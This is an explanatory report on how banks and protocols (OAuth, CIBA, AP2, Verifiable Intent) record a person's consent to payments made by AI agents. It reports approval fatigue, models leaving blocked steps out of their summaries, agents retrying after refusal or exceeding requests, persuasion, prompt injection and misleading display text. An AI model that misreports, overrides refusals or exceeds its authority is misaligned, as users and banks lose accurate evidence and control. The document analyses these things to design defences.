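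Still, in all the experiments many people approved altered details, and small changes were harder to spot. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) points out that international account numbers can run to 30 digits, which makes them even harder to check. *EthClipper* (2021) notes that owners of hardware wallets, which are small devices that store cryptocurrency keys, often check only the first or last few characters of an address, or none at all. A thief who can produce an address with the same ending can exploit this habit.

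Banks would normally hold a customer responsible for any payment she confirmed with the code. Alzomai and colleagues argue that this is unreasonable if a significant share of customers can't do the comparison reliably. The same reasoning seems to apply to Ana. If her bank showed her only a 30-digit number, her approval is weak evidence that she agreed to pay the account's owner.

The wallet experiment is more encouraging because participants who saw explanations were also more willing to sign a harmless login request (86.3% against 61.5%), so the explanations didn't simply frighten people into refusing. They became warier of a request to swap tokens, which the researchers had rated medium risk. But every explanation in the study was accurate, so the results don't show how people would respond to a confident, well-written explanation that was false.

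### What a 97% approval rate means

Coding agents ask for permission often, so their makers have a lot of data on approvals. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes these high rates to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

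The approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer can tell good requests from bad ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are bad. A perfect reviewer would approve 97%, and so would someone who refused 30 at random. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to know which requests are bad.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results are much better evidence of inattention than the 97% figure, though they probably exaggerate the problem because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. An automated reviewer did better in the same test, but Anthropic sells that reviewer.

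The habit also seems to form in real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. But they might have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually good. The paper argues that easier work wasn't the cause because the typical change didn't get smaller, though size is a rough measure of difficulty. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

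Many people stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do.

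How much people engage seems to depend on what they are reviewing. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, but 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because they see a danger in it, but they have presumably read it. When Ana approves "pay this roofer a $4,800 deposit", it is more like approving a plan than approving the fiftieth command in an afternoon. A bank deciding how much weight to give her approval should ask how many other requests she approved that day and what those requests looked like.

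### When the agent writes the summary

A bank writes the text on its own confirmation page, but when Ana uses an agent, the agent often writes the summary she reads before she approves. Her key signs the data rather than the summary, and nothing guarantees that the two match. An agent can create a mismatch by mistake, whereas the attackers at Bybit had to break into another company's systems to create one.

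A summary can also be accurate but leave out something important. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two of its tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. In Ana's case, the agent might try to check the roofer's license, fail to open the state's website, and write "Roofer is ready to start, deposit due Friday". The summary would be true, but Ana would probably wait if she knew the agent hadn't been able to check the license.

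The agent can also influence Ana's decision by persuading her. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The canvassers' targets knew that somebody wanted their money, but Ana expects her agent to be on her side, so she may be less guarded when it recommends raising the limit.

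Even if Ana refuses, the agent may try again. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It* had turned down several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. If Ana refuses three versions of a payment and accepts the fourth, the bank should see all four, because a record of only the last would make her look more willing than she was.

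Technical requests are the hardest to summarize accurately. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a short command that runs a script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains, and a display of the full command may not show what that code does.

For payments, a fairly simple fix is for the trusted display to ignore the agent's prose and fill in a fixed sentence from the data, such as "You will pay $4,800 to [account holder], today, from your checking account". The agent's explanation can appear below it, labeled as the agent's. This doesn't work as well for a ten-page contract, because no fixed sentence can capture it and somebody has to decide what matters. A second AI model from another company could write an independent summary. A disagreement between that summary and the agent's explanation would be a useful warning,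 but both models might miss the same clause.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Plain-language explanations have the best direct support, from Qin and Duan's experiment, and reading the details aloud has some. Asking for approval less often had a disappointing result in a test with ordinary users, even though Anthropic's testers did worse as prompts accumulated, which suggested that fewer prompts would help.

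*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group had to approve each action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

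The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked only about 40% of the excess actions, while those who decided on each action individually blocked about 60%. People with rules had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later, and they usually said yes when the agent asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead.

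Some of those approvals may have been sensible, because a user can welcome a helpful extra. Yan also added people to the group with rules after random assignment ended. But the result is a good reason not to assume that fewer prompts will make people more careful. Participants in every group reported feeling in control, so asking Ana whether she felt in control wouldn't help the bank much.

An automated reviewer can catch what tired people miss. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test, which is a strong reason to use one. But when software lets a payment through, the bank still doesn't know whether Ana agreed to it. The best use of such a reviewer is probably to handle routine actions, so that the few requests that reach Ana are worth reading.

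There is a strong argument for having Ana retype the amount and the account number, because the payment fails if she is careless. The studies above don't measure how well this works in practice. Its effectiveness also depends on where she gets the account number. If she copies it from the agent's message, typing carefully won't catch a wrong number, so she should take it from the roofer's invoice or call him.

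A second channel helps only if it is independent of the first and the person reads what arrives on it. In the 2012 thefts the channels were not independent, and in the text-message experiments people often didn't read the messages. Software can do some of the comparing. *IntegriScreen* (2020) used a phone to check the payment details on a computer screen, and tested this with 15 people and 56 simulated attacks. In one type of attack, which changed a field after three seconds of inactivity, only one person failed to correct the change.

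Planting known errors would show whether a particular reviewer is still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes this, along with rotating people between tasks and keeping anyone who benefits from an approval out of the review. These measures make sense for an employee who approves payments all day, and a company could keep the test results as evidence. But Ana would be annoyed if her bank regularly tested her with fake payments.

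None of the experiments here tested delays or comprehension questions. A compulsory wait of an hour would give Ana time to call someone if the roofer were pressuring her, though a patient fraudster could coach her through it. A question could produce evidence that she understood the terms, which a signature can't. Before she pays, the bank might ask, "If you cancel the job, will you get this deposit back?" If Ana answers "no" and pays anyway, she will find it hard to say later that nobody told her. The bank would have to write the question from the contract and keep the agent from answering it. It would also have to save the question for unusual payments, or Ana would soon learn to click through it too.

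## Delegated access with OAuth

Before Ana's agent can pay the roofer, it needs access to her bank account. If she gave it her password, it could do anything she can do, and the bank couldn't tell the two of them apart. The usual alternative is OAuth, a set of rules that lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing the password. South and colleagues give the example of a calendar service that needs to read someone's itinerary from an airline. An AI agent can ask for permission in the same way.

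OAuth's designers also wanted access to continue when the user is offline. This lets an agent work overnight, but it also means a permission can still be valid long after the user last thought about it.

### From the consent screen to the payment

Ana's bank would run an authorization server, which asks her for permission and issues access tokens, and a payment service, which accepts them. An access token is a string that lets software use a service within stated limits. The steps below follow Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of a specification for connecting AI systems to outside tools, with some technical details left out:

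1. The agent contacts the payment service without a token. The service refuses and replies with the scope it requires. A scope is a short label for a kind of access, such as "payments".
2. The agent picks a long random number and computes its hash. It then opens the authorization server's page in Ana's browser, and includes the scope and the hash in the request.
3. Ana logs in, unless her browser is already logged in. A consent screen asks whether the agent may make payments from her account, and she clicks "Allow".
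4. The authorization server sends the browser back to the agent with a short-lived string called an authorization code.
5. The agent sends the code and the random number directly to the authorization server. The server hashes the number, compares the result with the hash from step 2, and returns an access token.
6. The agent attaches the token to every payment request. The payment service checks that the token is valid, was meant for this service and includes the right scope.

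The code passes through the browser, where other software might copy it. A thief who copies the code can't use it, because he doesn't know the random number and can't work it out from the hash.

An access token usually works for anyone who holds it, like a train ticket with no name on it, so servers make it expire quickly, often within an hour. To spare Ana from clicking "Allow" every hour, the server may also give the agent a refresh token, which the agent can exchange for new access tokens. If she clicked "Allow" once on March 1 and the agent renewed an hourly token around the clock, the server would have issued more than 5,000 tokens by October 1.

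### Separating the agent from Ana

Services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth. The bank's log might show that Ana paid $4,800 at 10:14 on Thursday, although the agent made the payment while she was at work. This could also let her make a payment herself in the bank's app and later blame the agent.

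*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation. When software impersonates Ana, it appears to be Ana to any service that receives the token. Some tokens also identify the app that requested them, but this may not distinguish her agent from other copies of the same app.

The standard also supports delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity. The agent sends the authorization server one token that represents Ana and another that represents itself, and the server can issue a new token that identifies both. With names in place of real account identifiers, its contents might look like this:

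```
{
  "iss": "Ana's bank, authorization server",
  "aud": "Ana's bank, payment service",
  "exp": 1796403600,
  "scope": "payments",
  "sub": "Ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "Ana's agent"
  }
}
```

The outer "sub" field (for "subject") identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" (for "actor") identifies the agent. The other fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the expiry time. The expiry time is in seconds since the start of 1970 and here means 5 p.m. UTC on Friday, December 4, 2026. If the payment service copies both identifiers into its log, the bank can tell this payment from one that Ana made herself.

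The server doesn't have to issue such a token, though. Jones and colleagues leave that decision to its operator, and if the agent sends only Ana's token, impersonation is the only possible result. A token can also include a "may_act" field that lists who is allowed to act for Ana, which helps the server turn away a stranger's agent. (When one agent hands work to another, "act" fields can be nested, but the standard treats the earlier names as information only.)

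### A payee and a limit instead of "payments"

The token above would let the agent pay anyone any amount until Friday evening. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, also known as RFC 9396, provide a way to be more specific. The agent sends a structured description of what it wants to do, in a field called "authorization_details". For Ana's deposit, it might contain:

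```
{
  "type": "single_payment",
  "creditorName": "Hill Street Roofing",
  "creditorAccount": "account ending 4417",
  "maximumAmount": {
    "currency": "USD",
    "amount": "5000.00"
  },
  "payBy": "2026-12-04"
}
```

The authorization server uses these details to ask for Ana's consent and then makes them available to the payment service, which can refuse a payment of $5,001 or one to another roofer. Servers that support the standard should also be able to store the details with the record of her consent. Months later, the bank could compare the payment with the limits on file, without interpreting a chat message.

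The bank determines which conditions Ana can set and what they mean, because the standard doesn't define a payment format. The standard's payment example has an exact amount, and the fields "maximumAmount" and "payBy" are invented for Ana's example. The bank would have to create such fields and decide, for instance, whether $5,000 is a limit on each payment or on the total. If the limit applied to each payment, the agent could pay the roofer $4,800 twice. The server must also reject any field it doesn't recognize, so if Ana wanted the agent to wait for a written contract and the bank had no field for that, she couldn't include the condition.

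The bank also decides how to present the details to her. The stored record shows what the server asked her to approve, but the screen may have left out the account number or shown it in small print, so the bank should also keep a copy of the screen.

The details normally travel through Ana's browser, so someone who controlled the browser could change $5,000 to $50,000 before the consent screen appeared. The agent can prevent this by signing the request or sending it directly to the bank. If the agent itself asked for the wrong amount, neither precaution helps, and Ana has to notice the error on the consent screen.

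### Asking Ana when the payment is due

An agent often discovers partway through a task that it needs approval, when Ana may not be at the browser. Backchannel approval handles this case. The OpenID Foundation's version is Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA).

Suppose the agent is ready to pay on Thursday. It sends a request to the bank's authorization server, which alerts Ana on her phone. She can approve or refuse when she has time, and the agent can do other work while it waits. The agent gets her answer by checking with the server from time to time ("poll"), by receiving an alert that a decision is ready ("ping"), or by receiving the result itself ("push").

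This produces much better evidence than an old click on "Allow". The bank would have a record that someone with Ana's phone approved a request on the day of the payment. If the phone also required a face unlock, the evidence would be even better. Because the approval happens on a separate device, an agent that controls only her laptop can't approve its own request.

The request can include a short text, called a binding message, to explain what the approval is for. South expects such messages to help people make informed decisions, but the agent supplies the text, which could be misleading. A safer design would put the payee and amount in "authorization_details", which Lodderstedt and colleagues allow in backchannel requests, and have the bank write the message on Ana's phone from those fields. To limit approval fatigue, the bank should use these requests only for unusual or expensive steps.

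### Proposals for AI agents

South and colleagues propose adding an agent's identity and the user's own signature to OAuth. Ana would log in to an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that confirms her identity to other websites, and register her agent there. Three tokens would support the agent's requests. An ID token from the provider would identify Ana, and an agent-ID token would describe the agent, possibly including its known limitations. Ana would sign the third, a delegation token, which would refer to the other two (for example by their hashes) and specify when her permission ends. It could also list what the agent may do.

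Ana's signature would improve on ordinary OAuth, in which she clicks a button and the server creates all the evidence. But like any other signature, it would show only that someone used her key on that text, so the paper goes too far when it suggests that the signature would "ensure that the user knowingly granted" the listed powers.

Limits are easy to write in plain language, but an AI model can misread them or an attacker can manipulate the model. South and colleagues propose that a model translate Ana's words into structured rules, which she would review before they took effect. They acknowledge that she might miss a translation error, and they leave tests of the translation's reliability to future work.

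They also recommend relying mainly on limits to what the agent can reach, since ordinary software can enforce those. For example, Ana could give the agent access only to an account with $5,000 in it. That limit would hold even if the agent misunderstood her instructions, though it wouldn't stop a payment to the wrong roofer.

The design has drawbacks. Ana might have to sign in separately for each service her agent uses, and the OpenID provider could track which services those are.

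In the broader OpenID Foundation paper, South concludes that existing OAuth works well when one organization controls the services and the user is present, but falls short when agents work for days, deal with several organizations or serve several people at once. Ana's deposit is close to the easy case because her bank runs both the authorization server and the payment service. If she also wanted the agent to order shingles from a supplier and apply to the city for a permit, the three organizations might each record her consent differently.

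The paper also points out that a button click is a clear signal, while an agent often has to interpret a forwarded email, a photograph or a voice message. Suppose Ana forwards the roofer's email and adds "please handle this". The agent might infer that she wants to pay the deposit and request a token for exactly that payment. Every later record would then precisely describe a decision Ana may not have made, unless she read the details on the consent screen.

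Agents that operate a web browser bypass these controls. If Ana's agent uses the bank's website while she is logged in, it doesn't need a token, and South says its actions are nearly impossible to tell from hers. The agent could presumably also click "Allow" on a consent screen. A bank that expects its customers to use these agents shouldn't accept a click in the browser as proof of consent to anything important.

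For bank transfers and other irreversible actions, South recommends FAPI, a stricter version of OAuth. It ties each token to a particular piece of software, so a thief can't use a stolen copy, and it has strict rules for logging consent. This seems a sensible minimum for Ana's bank.

### Drafts and current rules

The IETF has many proposals about agents but no settled standard for them. An early one, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025), would require the consent request to identify the particular agent that wants access. It would also require that agent to prove its identity before receiving a token. Ana would then have known which agent she was approving. The draft expired in February 2026.

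Newer drafts mostly try to combine existing parts. Kasselman et al. (2026) propose OAuth as the framework for delegating users' authority to agents. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that different kinds of token still lack a consistent way to identify the agent. Banks and merchants could therefore record the same delegation differently, which would make their logs harder to compare in a dispute.

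Two of the drafts deal with consent more directly. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) includes evidence of the user's consent among its elements. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) requires consent from a logged-in user and ties the resulting tokens to one service and one holder. It does not cover spending budgets or the storage of audit records, and Ana's bank would need both. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so none of these should be treated as an agreed rule. OAuth 2.1, a cleaned-up version of the main standard, was also still a draft in March 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*.

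Developers already rely on OAuth 2.1 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to connect to tools. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, authorization is optional. A tool server that supports authorization over the web should follow MCP's rules, which require OAuth 2.1, while a program on Ana's computer should take its credentials from its environment. The working draft of a later version keeps these rules.

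MCP has detailed rules for protecting tokens, but it leaves the consent screen to whoever runs the authorization server. Its diagram of the whole exchange shows Ana's part as a note that reads "User authorizes". A server can therefore comply fully and still show her a screen with almost no information.

The rules can also obscure which agent made a request. An MCP server must accept only tokens meant for itself and must not pass them on, which prevents a dishonest tool from reusing Ana's token elsewhere. But if her agent pays through a tool server run by another company, that server needs separate access to her bank. South wrote in 2025 that this second connection often relied on custom arrangements. Unless the tool server forwards the agent's identity in some other way, the bank's log may contain only the tool company's name.

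The July version also clarifies how agents can keep working after the user has left. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that it documents how to request refresh tokens, and that an agent that needs more access should request its earlier permissions along with the new ones. Requesting the earlier permissions again prevents the agent from losing access halfway through a job, but it could also make the consent screen harder to read, because the one permission that is new to Ana may be listed among five she has seen before.

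### What the bank can prove with OAuth

Suppose the bank used ordinary OAuth, and Ana denies agreeing to the $4,800 payment. Its records show that the "payments" scope was approved on March 1 from a browser logged in to her account, that the authorization server issued a refresh token, and that the agent used a token derived from it to pay the roofer in December. Even if these records are accurate, they don't prove that Ana agreed to the payment. Her son could have been using the browser, and the consent screen in March can't have mentioned a roofer she hadn't met.

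The bank could improve the record by asking for a fresh face unlock at the consent screen and recording how Ana logged in. A sample token in Rich Authorization Requests has a field for the login method, along with a transaction number that links the entries in different logs.

The age of the consent matters too. A click from nine months ago may be good evidence that Ana gave the agent a standing permission, but it is weak evidence that she wanted this particular payment. If the only limit was the word "payments", the bank would be relying on a permission so broad that Ana probably never considered what it included.

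A valid token doesn't prove that the permission was still in force. If Ana withdrew it on Wednesday, access tokens the server had already issued might have kept working until they expired. Jones and colleagues also warn that a token obtained through an exchange isn't closely tied to the original, so cancelling the original doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. South describes systems that send cancellations to other services almost immediately, and suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token. A one-payment limit would suit the deposit. In a dispute, the bank should check whether the payment came before or after any withdrawal of permission.

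A roofer's lawyer who obtains a signed token can verify that the bank's server issued it and that its contents haven't changed. But the server signed it, so the lawyer still has to take the bank's word that Ana was involved. A court might reasonably trust a regulated bank's routine records, especially if they were made before anyone had a reason to lie. It should be more skeptical of a start-up that runs the agent, the authorization server and the only copy of the log, and that would owe Ana $4,800 if its records were wrong.

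A detailed request, a fresh approval on Ana's phone and a token that identifies both her and the agent would give the bank a strong record of this payment. But the record would still be the bank's own, so Ana would have to sign the terms with her own key for the roofer to check her approval without trusting the bank's log.

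## Signed mandates for agent payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts a person's terms into signed records called mandates, which the roofer can check without access to the bank's log. Google published the first version in 2025. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes after the user has left, according to *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of the protocol (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026).

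AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. In Ana's case they would be:

- Shopping agent: Ana's agent, which arranges the order and makes the purchase.
- Merchant: the roofer, who provides the order and completes it.
- Credential provider: Ana's bank, which releases a means of payment after checking that the agent may use it.
- Merchant payment processor: the company that collects the money for the roofer.
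- Trusted Surface: the screen on which Ana reads the terms and agrees to them.

One company may play several of these roles, or all five, so the bank should find out who played each one before treating their records as independent evidence.

A language model may run any role except the Trusted Surface, which must consist of ordinary code because AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker. The document assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or message take control of a model. Ordinary code can fail too, but an auditor can test it and expect it to behave the same way next time.

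There are two types of mandate. A checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. A payment mandate goes to the bank, the card network and the payment processor, and covers how much the agent may pay and to whom. Either type can be open, with set limits, or closed, for one exact transaction.

### When Ana is present

Suppose Ana is holding her phone when the roofer's invoice arrives. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the human-present flow roughly as follows:

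1. The agent settles the order with the roofer's system, which signs an invoice for $4,800. (AP2 calls the signed invoice a checkout.)
2. The agent asks Ana's bank which payment methods she has and picks one.
3. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, and sends both to the Trusted Surface.
4. The Trusted Surface displays them, asks for Ana's face or fingerprint, and signs them if she agrees. Both mandates contain the hash of the roofer's invoice.
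5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the bank, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the roofer, whose system compares the mandate with the invoice and asks the processor to collect the money.
7. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this invoice and signs a payment receipt. The roofer's system signs a checkout receipt.

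If someone attached Ana's payment mandate to a different invoice, the hashes would not match. According to the specification, an ordinary checkout page could often replace this flow, since the user approves the final order anyway. Mandates matter more when the user is away and can't approve the order directly.

### When the agent pays later

In the human-not-present flow, Ana approves limits and the agent fills in the rest. Suppose she gives her instruction on Wednesday. The agent repeats back what it thinks she wants and writes the open mandates, and the Trusted Surface shows them to her and signs them when she agrees. With invented values, and with words in place of the long hashes and keys, her open payment mandate might look like this:

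```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [
        { "id": "hsr-4417", "name": "Hill Street Roofing" }
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD",
      "max": 500000
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.execution_date",
      "not_after": "2026-12-04T17:00:00Z"
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.reference",
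      "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of Ana's open checkout mandate"
    }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "the agent's public key" },
  "exp": 1796403600
}
```

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines each of these limits. The maximum is in cents, so 500000 means $5,000. The "exp" field makes the mandate expire at 5 p.m. UTC on Friday, and "not_after" sets the latest time for the payment itself. Without "not_after", the agent could use the mandate on Friday to schedule a payment for Monday. The "cnf" field contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's private key.

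On Thursday the roofer's system signs an invoice for $4,800. The agent writes a closed payment mandate with the amount, the payee and the account to charge, and adds two hashes:

transaction_id = *H*(the roofer's signed invoice)

sd_hash = *H*(Ana's open mandate)

It signs the result with its own key and sends both mandates to the bank. The table shows the bank's main checks for this request and for two others. In one, the roofer finds rotten boards and bills $5,200 instead of $4,800. In the other, the agent has already paid $4,800 when it submits a second $4,800 invoice from the same roofer.

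| Check by the bank | $4,800 | $5,200 instead | Second $4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The open mandate's signature is valid | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The agent signed with the key the open mandate names | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The closed mandate contains this open mandate's hash | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The payee is on Ana's list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The amount is at most $5,000 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
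| The request and the payment meet Friday's deadline | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The bank has not accepted this mandate before | Pass | Pass | Fail, if the bank keeps track |

The bank must refuse the $5,200 request and return a signed receipt that contains an error. The agent can then ask Ana to approve the exact amount through the human-present flow. Her approval of $5,200 would be better evidence than the original mandate, since she would have seen the final price.

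The second $4,800 request is more dangerous because it still satisfies every limit written in the mandate. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting a new closed mandate under the same open one unless it has a receipt showing that the previous closed mandate was rejected. Oddly, the security page assigns this duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", the language model, which every other party is supposed to distrust under AP2. Banks, networks and processors "MAY" reject the duplicate. Elsewhere, the documentation suggests a better approach, in which ordinary code guards the agent's key and inspects each closed mandate before signing it. Ana's bank should still keep its own list of used mandates, because it can't see whether the agent's maker followed that advice.

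As with OAuth's payment details, Ana can make the agent wait for a written contract only if somebody defines a constraint for it. A bank that doesn't recognize the new constraint must refuse the payment. This is a sensible default, since a bank that ignored the constraint would let the agent pay without a contract, and Ana's signature would appear to authorize the payment.

### What the roofer doesn't see

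Suppose Ana had approved three roofers and left the choice to the agent. She might not want each of them to know about the others. With selective disclosure, her signed mandate can contain a digest in place of each name:

digest = *H*(random salt, roofer's details)

The agent reveals the salt and details of the roofer it chose. The verifier computes the digest, finds it in the signed list, and learns nothing about the other two. The salt prevents a roofer from hashing his competitors' names to check whether they are on the list. The Trusted Surface can also add decoy digests to hide how many roofers Ana approved.

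A dishonest agent can't bypass the list of approved merchants by hiding all of it, because the merchant's check fails if the agent reveals none of them.

Using two types of mandate also protects Ana's bargaining position. Her $5,000 ceiling is in the payment mandate, and the roofer normally receives only the checkout mandate. If he knew the ceiling, he might bill the full $5,000. But a merchant may act as its own payment processor, and would then probably see the ceiling when it checked the payment mandate.

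In a dispute, the invoice's hash shows which checkout mandate and payment mandate belong together. Someone also needs to have kept the salts and hidden details, because nobody can recover a name from its digest alone.

### Whose key signs for Ana

AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to create a mandate, and they produce very different evidence.

In the user credential model, an issuer such as Ana's bank has already checked her identity and tied a credential to a key in her wallet app. The wallet acts as the Trusted Surface and signs the mandate with that key. A court relying on this signature would have to trust that the issuer enrolled the right person, that nobody else unlocked the key, and that the wallet showed Ana the terms. The signature doesn't depend on trusting the company that made the agent, and the same credential works with any number of agents.

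In the trusted agent provider model, Ana doesn't need a credential. The company that provides her agent shows her the terms in its own app, records her approval and signs the mandate with the company's key. The signature proves that the company vouched for her approval. A court would have to trust the company's login system, screen and honesty, much as it would with an OAuth server's log. But outsiders can verify that nobody has changed the mandate since the company signed it.

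The provider must ensure that the agent can't reach the signing key or use it without the Trusted Surface. Verifiers have to decide which providers to trust. They can find a provider's public key through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles the purchase as a whole. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) requires a company operating under the provider model to publish at least one signing key.

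AP2's documentation can hide the difference because it calls the signing key "user_sk" in both models and explains in a note that this may be the provider's key. A bank that receives a "user-signed" mandate should therefore record whose key signed it. The provider model seems adequate for buying a lamp, where the provider's refund policy matters more than proof. Ana's own credential is clearly better for a large or irreversible payment.

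The two models can also overlap, since a provider may issue credentials to its own users. The mandate would then be signed with Ana's key, but the court would still depend on the provider, now for the identity check.

### Who checks the text on the screen

AP2 requires the Trusted Surface to show Ana the mandate's content, but with its sample request, the text she sees could differ from the mandate. To get a purchase approved, the agent sends the wallet two separate objects. One contains the text to display, including the merchant's name, the amount and a table of items, and the other contains the mandates. The agent writes both, and AP2 doesn't explicitly specify a check that they match.

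An agent could therefore put "$4,800 to Hill Street Roofing" in the display object and a different payee in the mandate. The wallet is in the best position to catch this because it has both objects before anyone signs. It could compare them or, better, generate the display from the mandate. The wallet can sign both objects, so an investigator might also find the mismatch afterwards if somebody kept the display object.

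Aviv and colleagues list this mismatch as a threat. They recommend that the Trusted Surface show the exact maximum, point out when a mandate has no limit on the payee, and sign only what it displayed. A verifier can't tell from the signature whether a wallet did any of this.

Even when the dispute checks succeed, the mandates are evidence only of what the key signed. The specification therefore overstates their value when it says they can then serve as evidence of what the user "saw". To establish what Ana saw, the bank would also need to know which wallet and version she used and how that version built its display.

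### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026, draft version 0.1) is a related format developed with Google. It links the card provider, the user and the agent through signed layers. Each layer specifies the key that must sign the next one.

| Layer | Who signs | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | Ana's email address, the last four digits of her card and her device's public key | About a year |
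| 2, Ana present | Ana's device | The final order and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, Ana absent | Ana's device | Her limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, only if Ana is absent | The agent | The final payment, for the card network, and the final order, for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

To check the $4,800 payment, the card network would first verify the provider's signature on layer 1, which contains Ana's device key. It would use that key to verify her limits in layer 2, which also specifies the agent's key. It would then use the agent's key to verify the final payment and compare that payment with the limits. This design resembles AP2's user credential model because Ana's device signs layer 2.

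The lifetimes prevent some of the problems with old permissions. If Ana had approved her agent on March 1 under these rules, her approval would have expired by the end of the month, whereas an OAuth refresh token could still work in December. The five-minute limit on layer 3 also leaves a thief little time to reuse a stolen payment record. AP2 is less strict and only recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task.

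Mastercard separates limits that software can enforce from fields that only describe what the user wants. A verifier can test the amount, payee and merchant when the agent pays, but the product name, brand, color and size are only informational. Suppose Ana asks her agent to buy gray shingles for up to $2,000 from a named supplier, and it pays $1,900 for brown ones. The payment would pass all three tests. The word "gray" would still help her in a dispute, because the supplier or the agent's maker couldn't easily claim that she never mentioned a color. If a detail is essential, the agent should identify the exact item. AP2's checkout mandate can list acceptable item numbers, which the merchant must compare with the order.

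### Budgets that no single mandate can show

Suppose Ana lets her agent spend $300 a month on building supplies. In the first three weeks, it spends $70, $90 and $85:

$300 − ($70 + $90 + $85) = $55

Another $70 purchase must fail because it would bring the total to $315. But its closed mandate looks just like the one for the first $70 purchase, which was allowed, so the verifier can't detect the problem without knowing what the agent has already spent.

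AP2 has a budget constraint, and it requires the verifier to apply a rule that amounts to

new amount + sum of earlier approved amounts ≤ budget

and to update the sum after each approval. It doesn't specify where this total is stored. If Ana's agent can pay through two credential providers, one might have approved the $70 and $85 purchases and the other the $90 purchase. Each would compare another $70 with its own total, get $225 or $160, and approve it. Even a single provider can make this mistake if two requests arrive together and it checks both before updating the total.

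The budget also covers the mandate's whole life, and AP2 has no way to reset it each month. The "MONTHLY" setting doesn't solve this, because it makes the agent wait a month between purchases. To get a monthly budget, Ana could sign a new mandate each month, set to allow purchases on demand and expire on the last day of the month.

FARIGATE, a small vendor's product for checking agents' requests, saves AP2's budget and recurrence limits as evidence, but its documentation lists enforcing them across several purchases as future work. Ana could use this evidence to prove afterwards that her agent had overspent, but the payment would already have gone through.

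EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, proposed a shared record of consumer authorizations in a draft framework published in September 2026 (EMVCo, 2026). Participants in a payment could use its Intent Services to register what a consumer authorized, look it up and update its status before, during and after a transaction. In Ana's case, both providers could check one record, see that $55 remained and refuse the $70 purchase. EMVCo presents the services as an addition to signed formats such as Verifiable Intent, which prove what she authorized but don't keep a running total.

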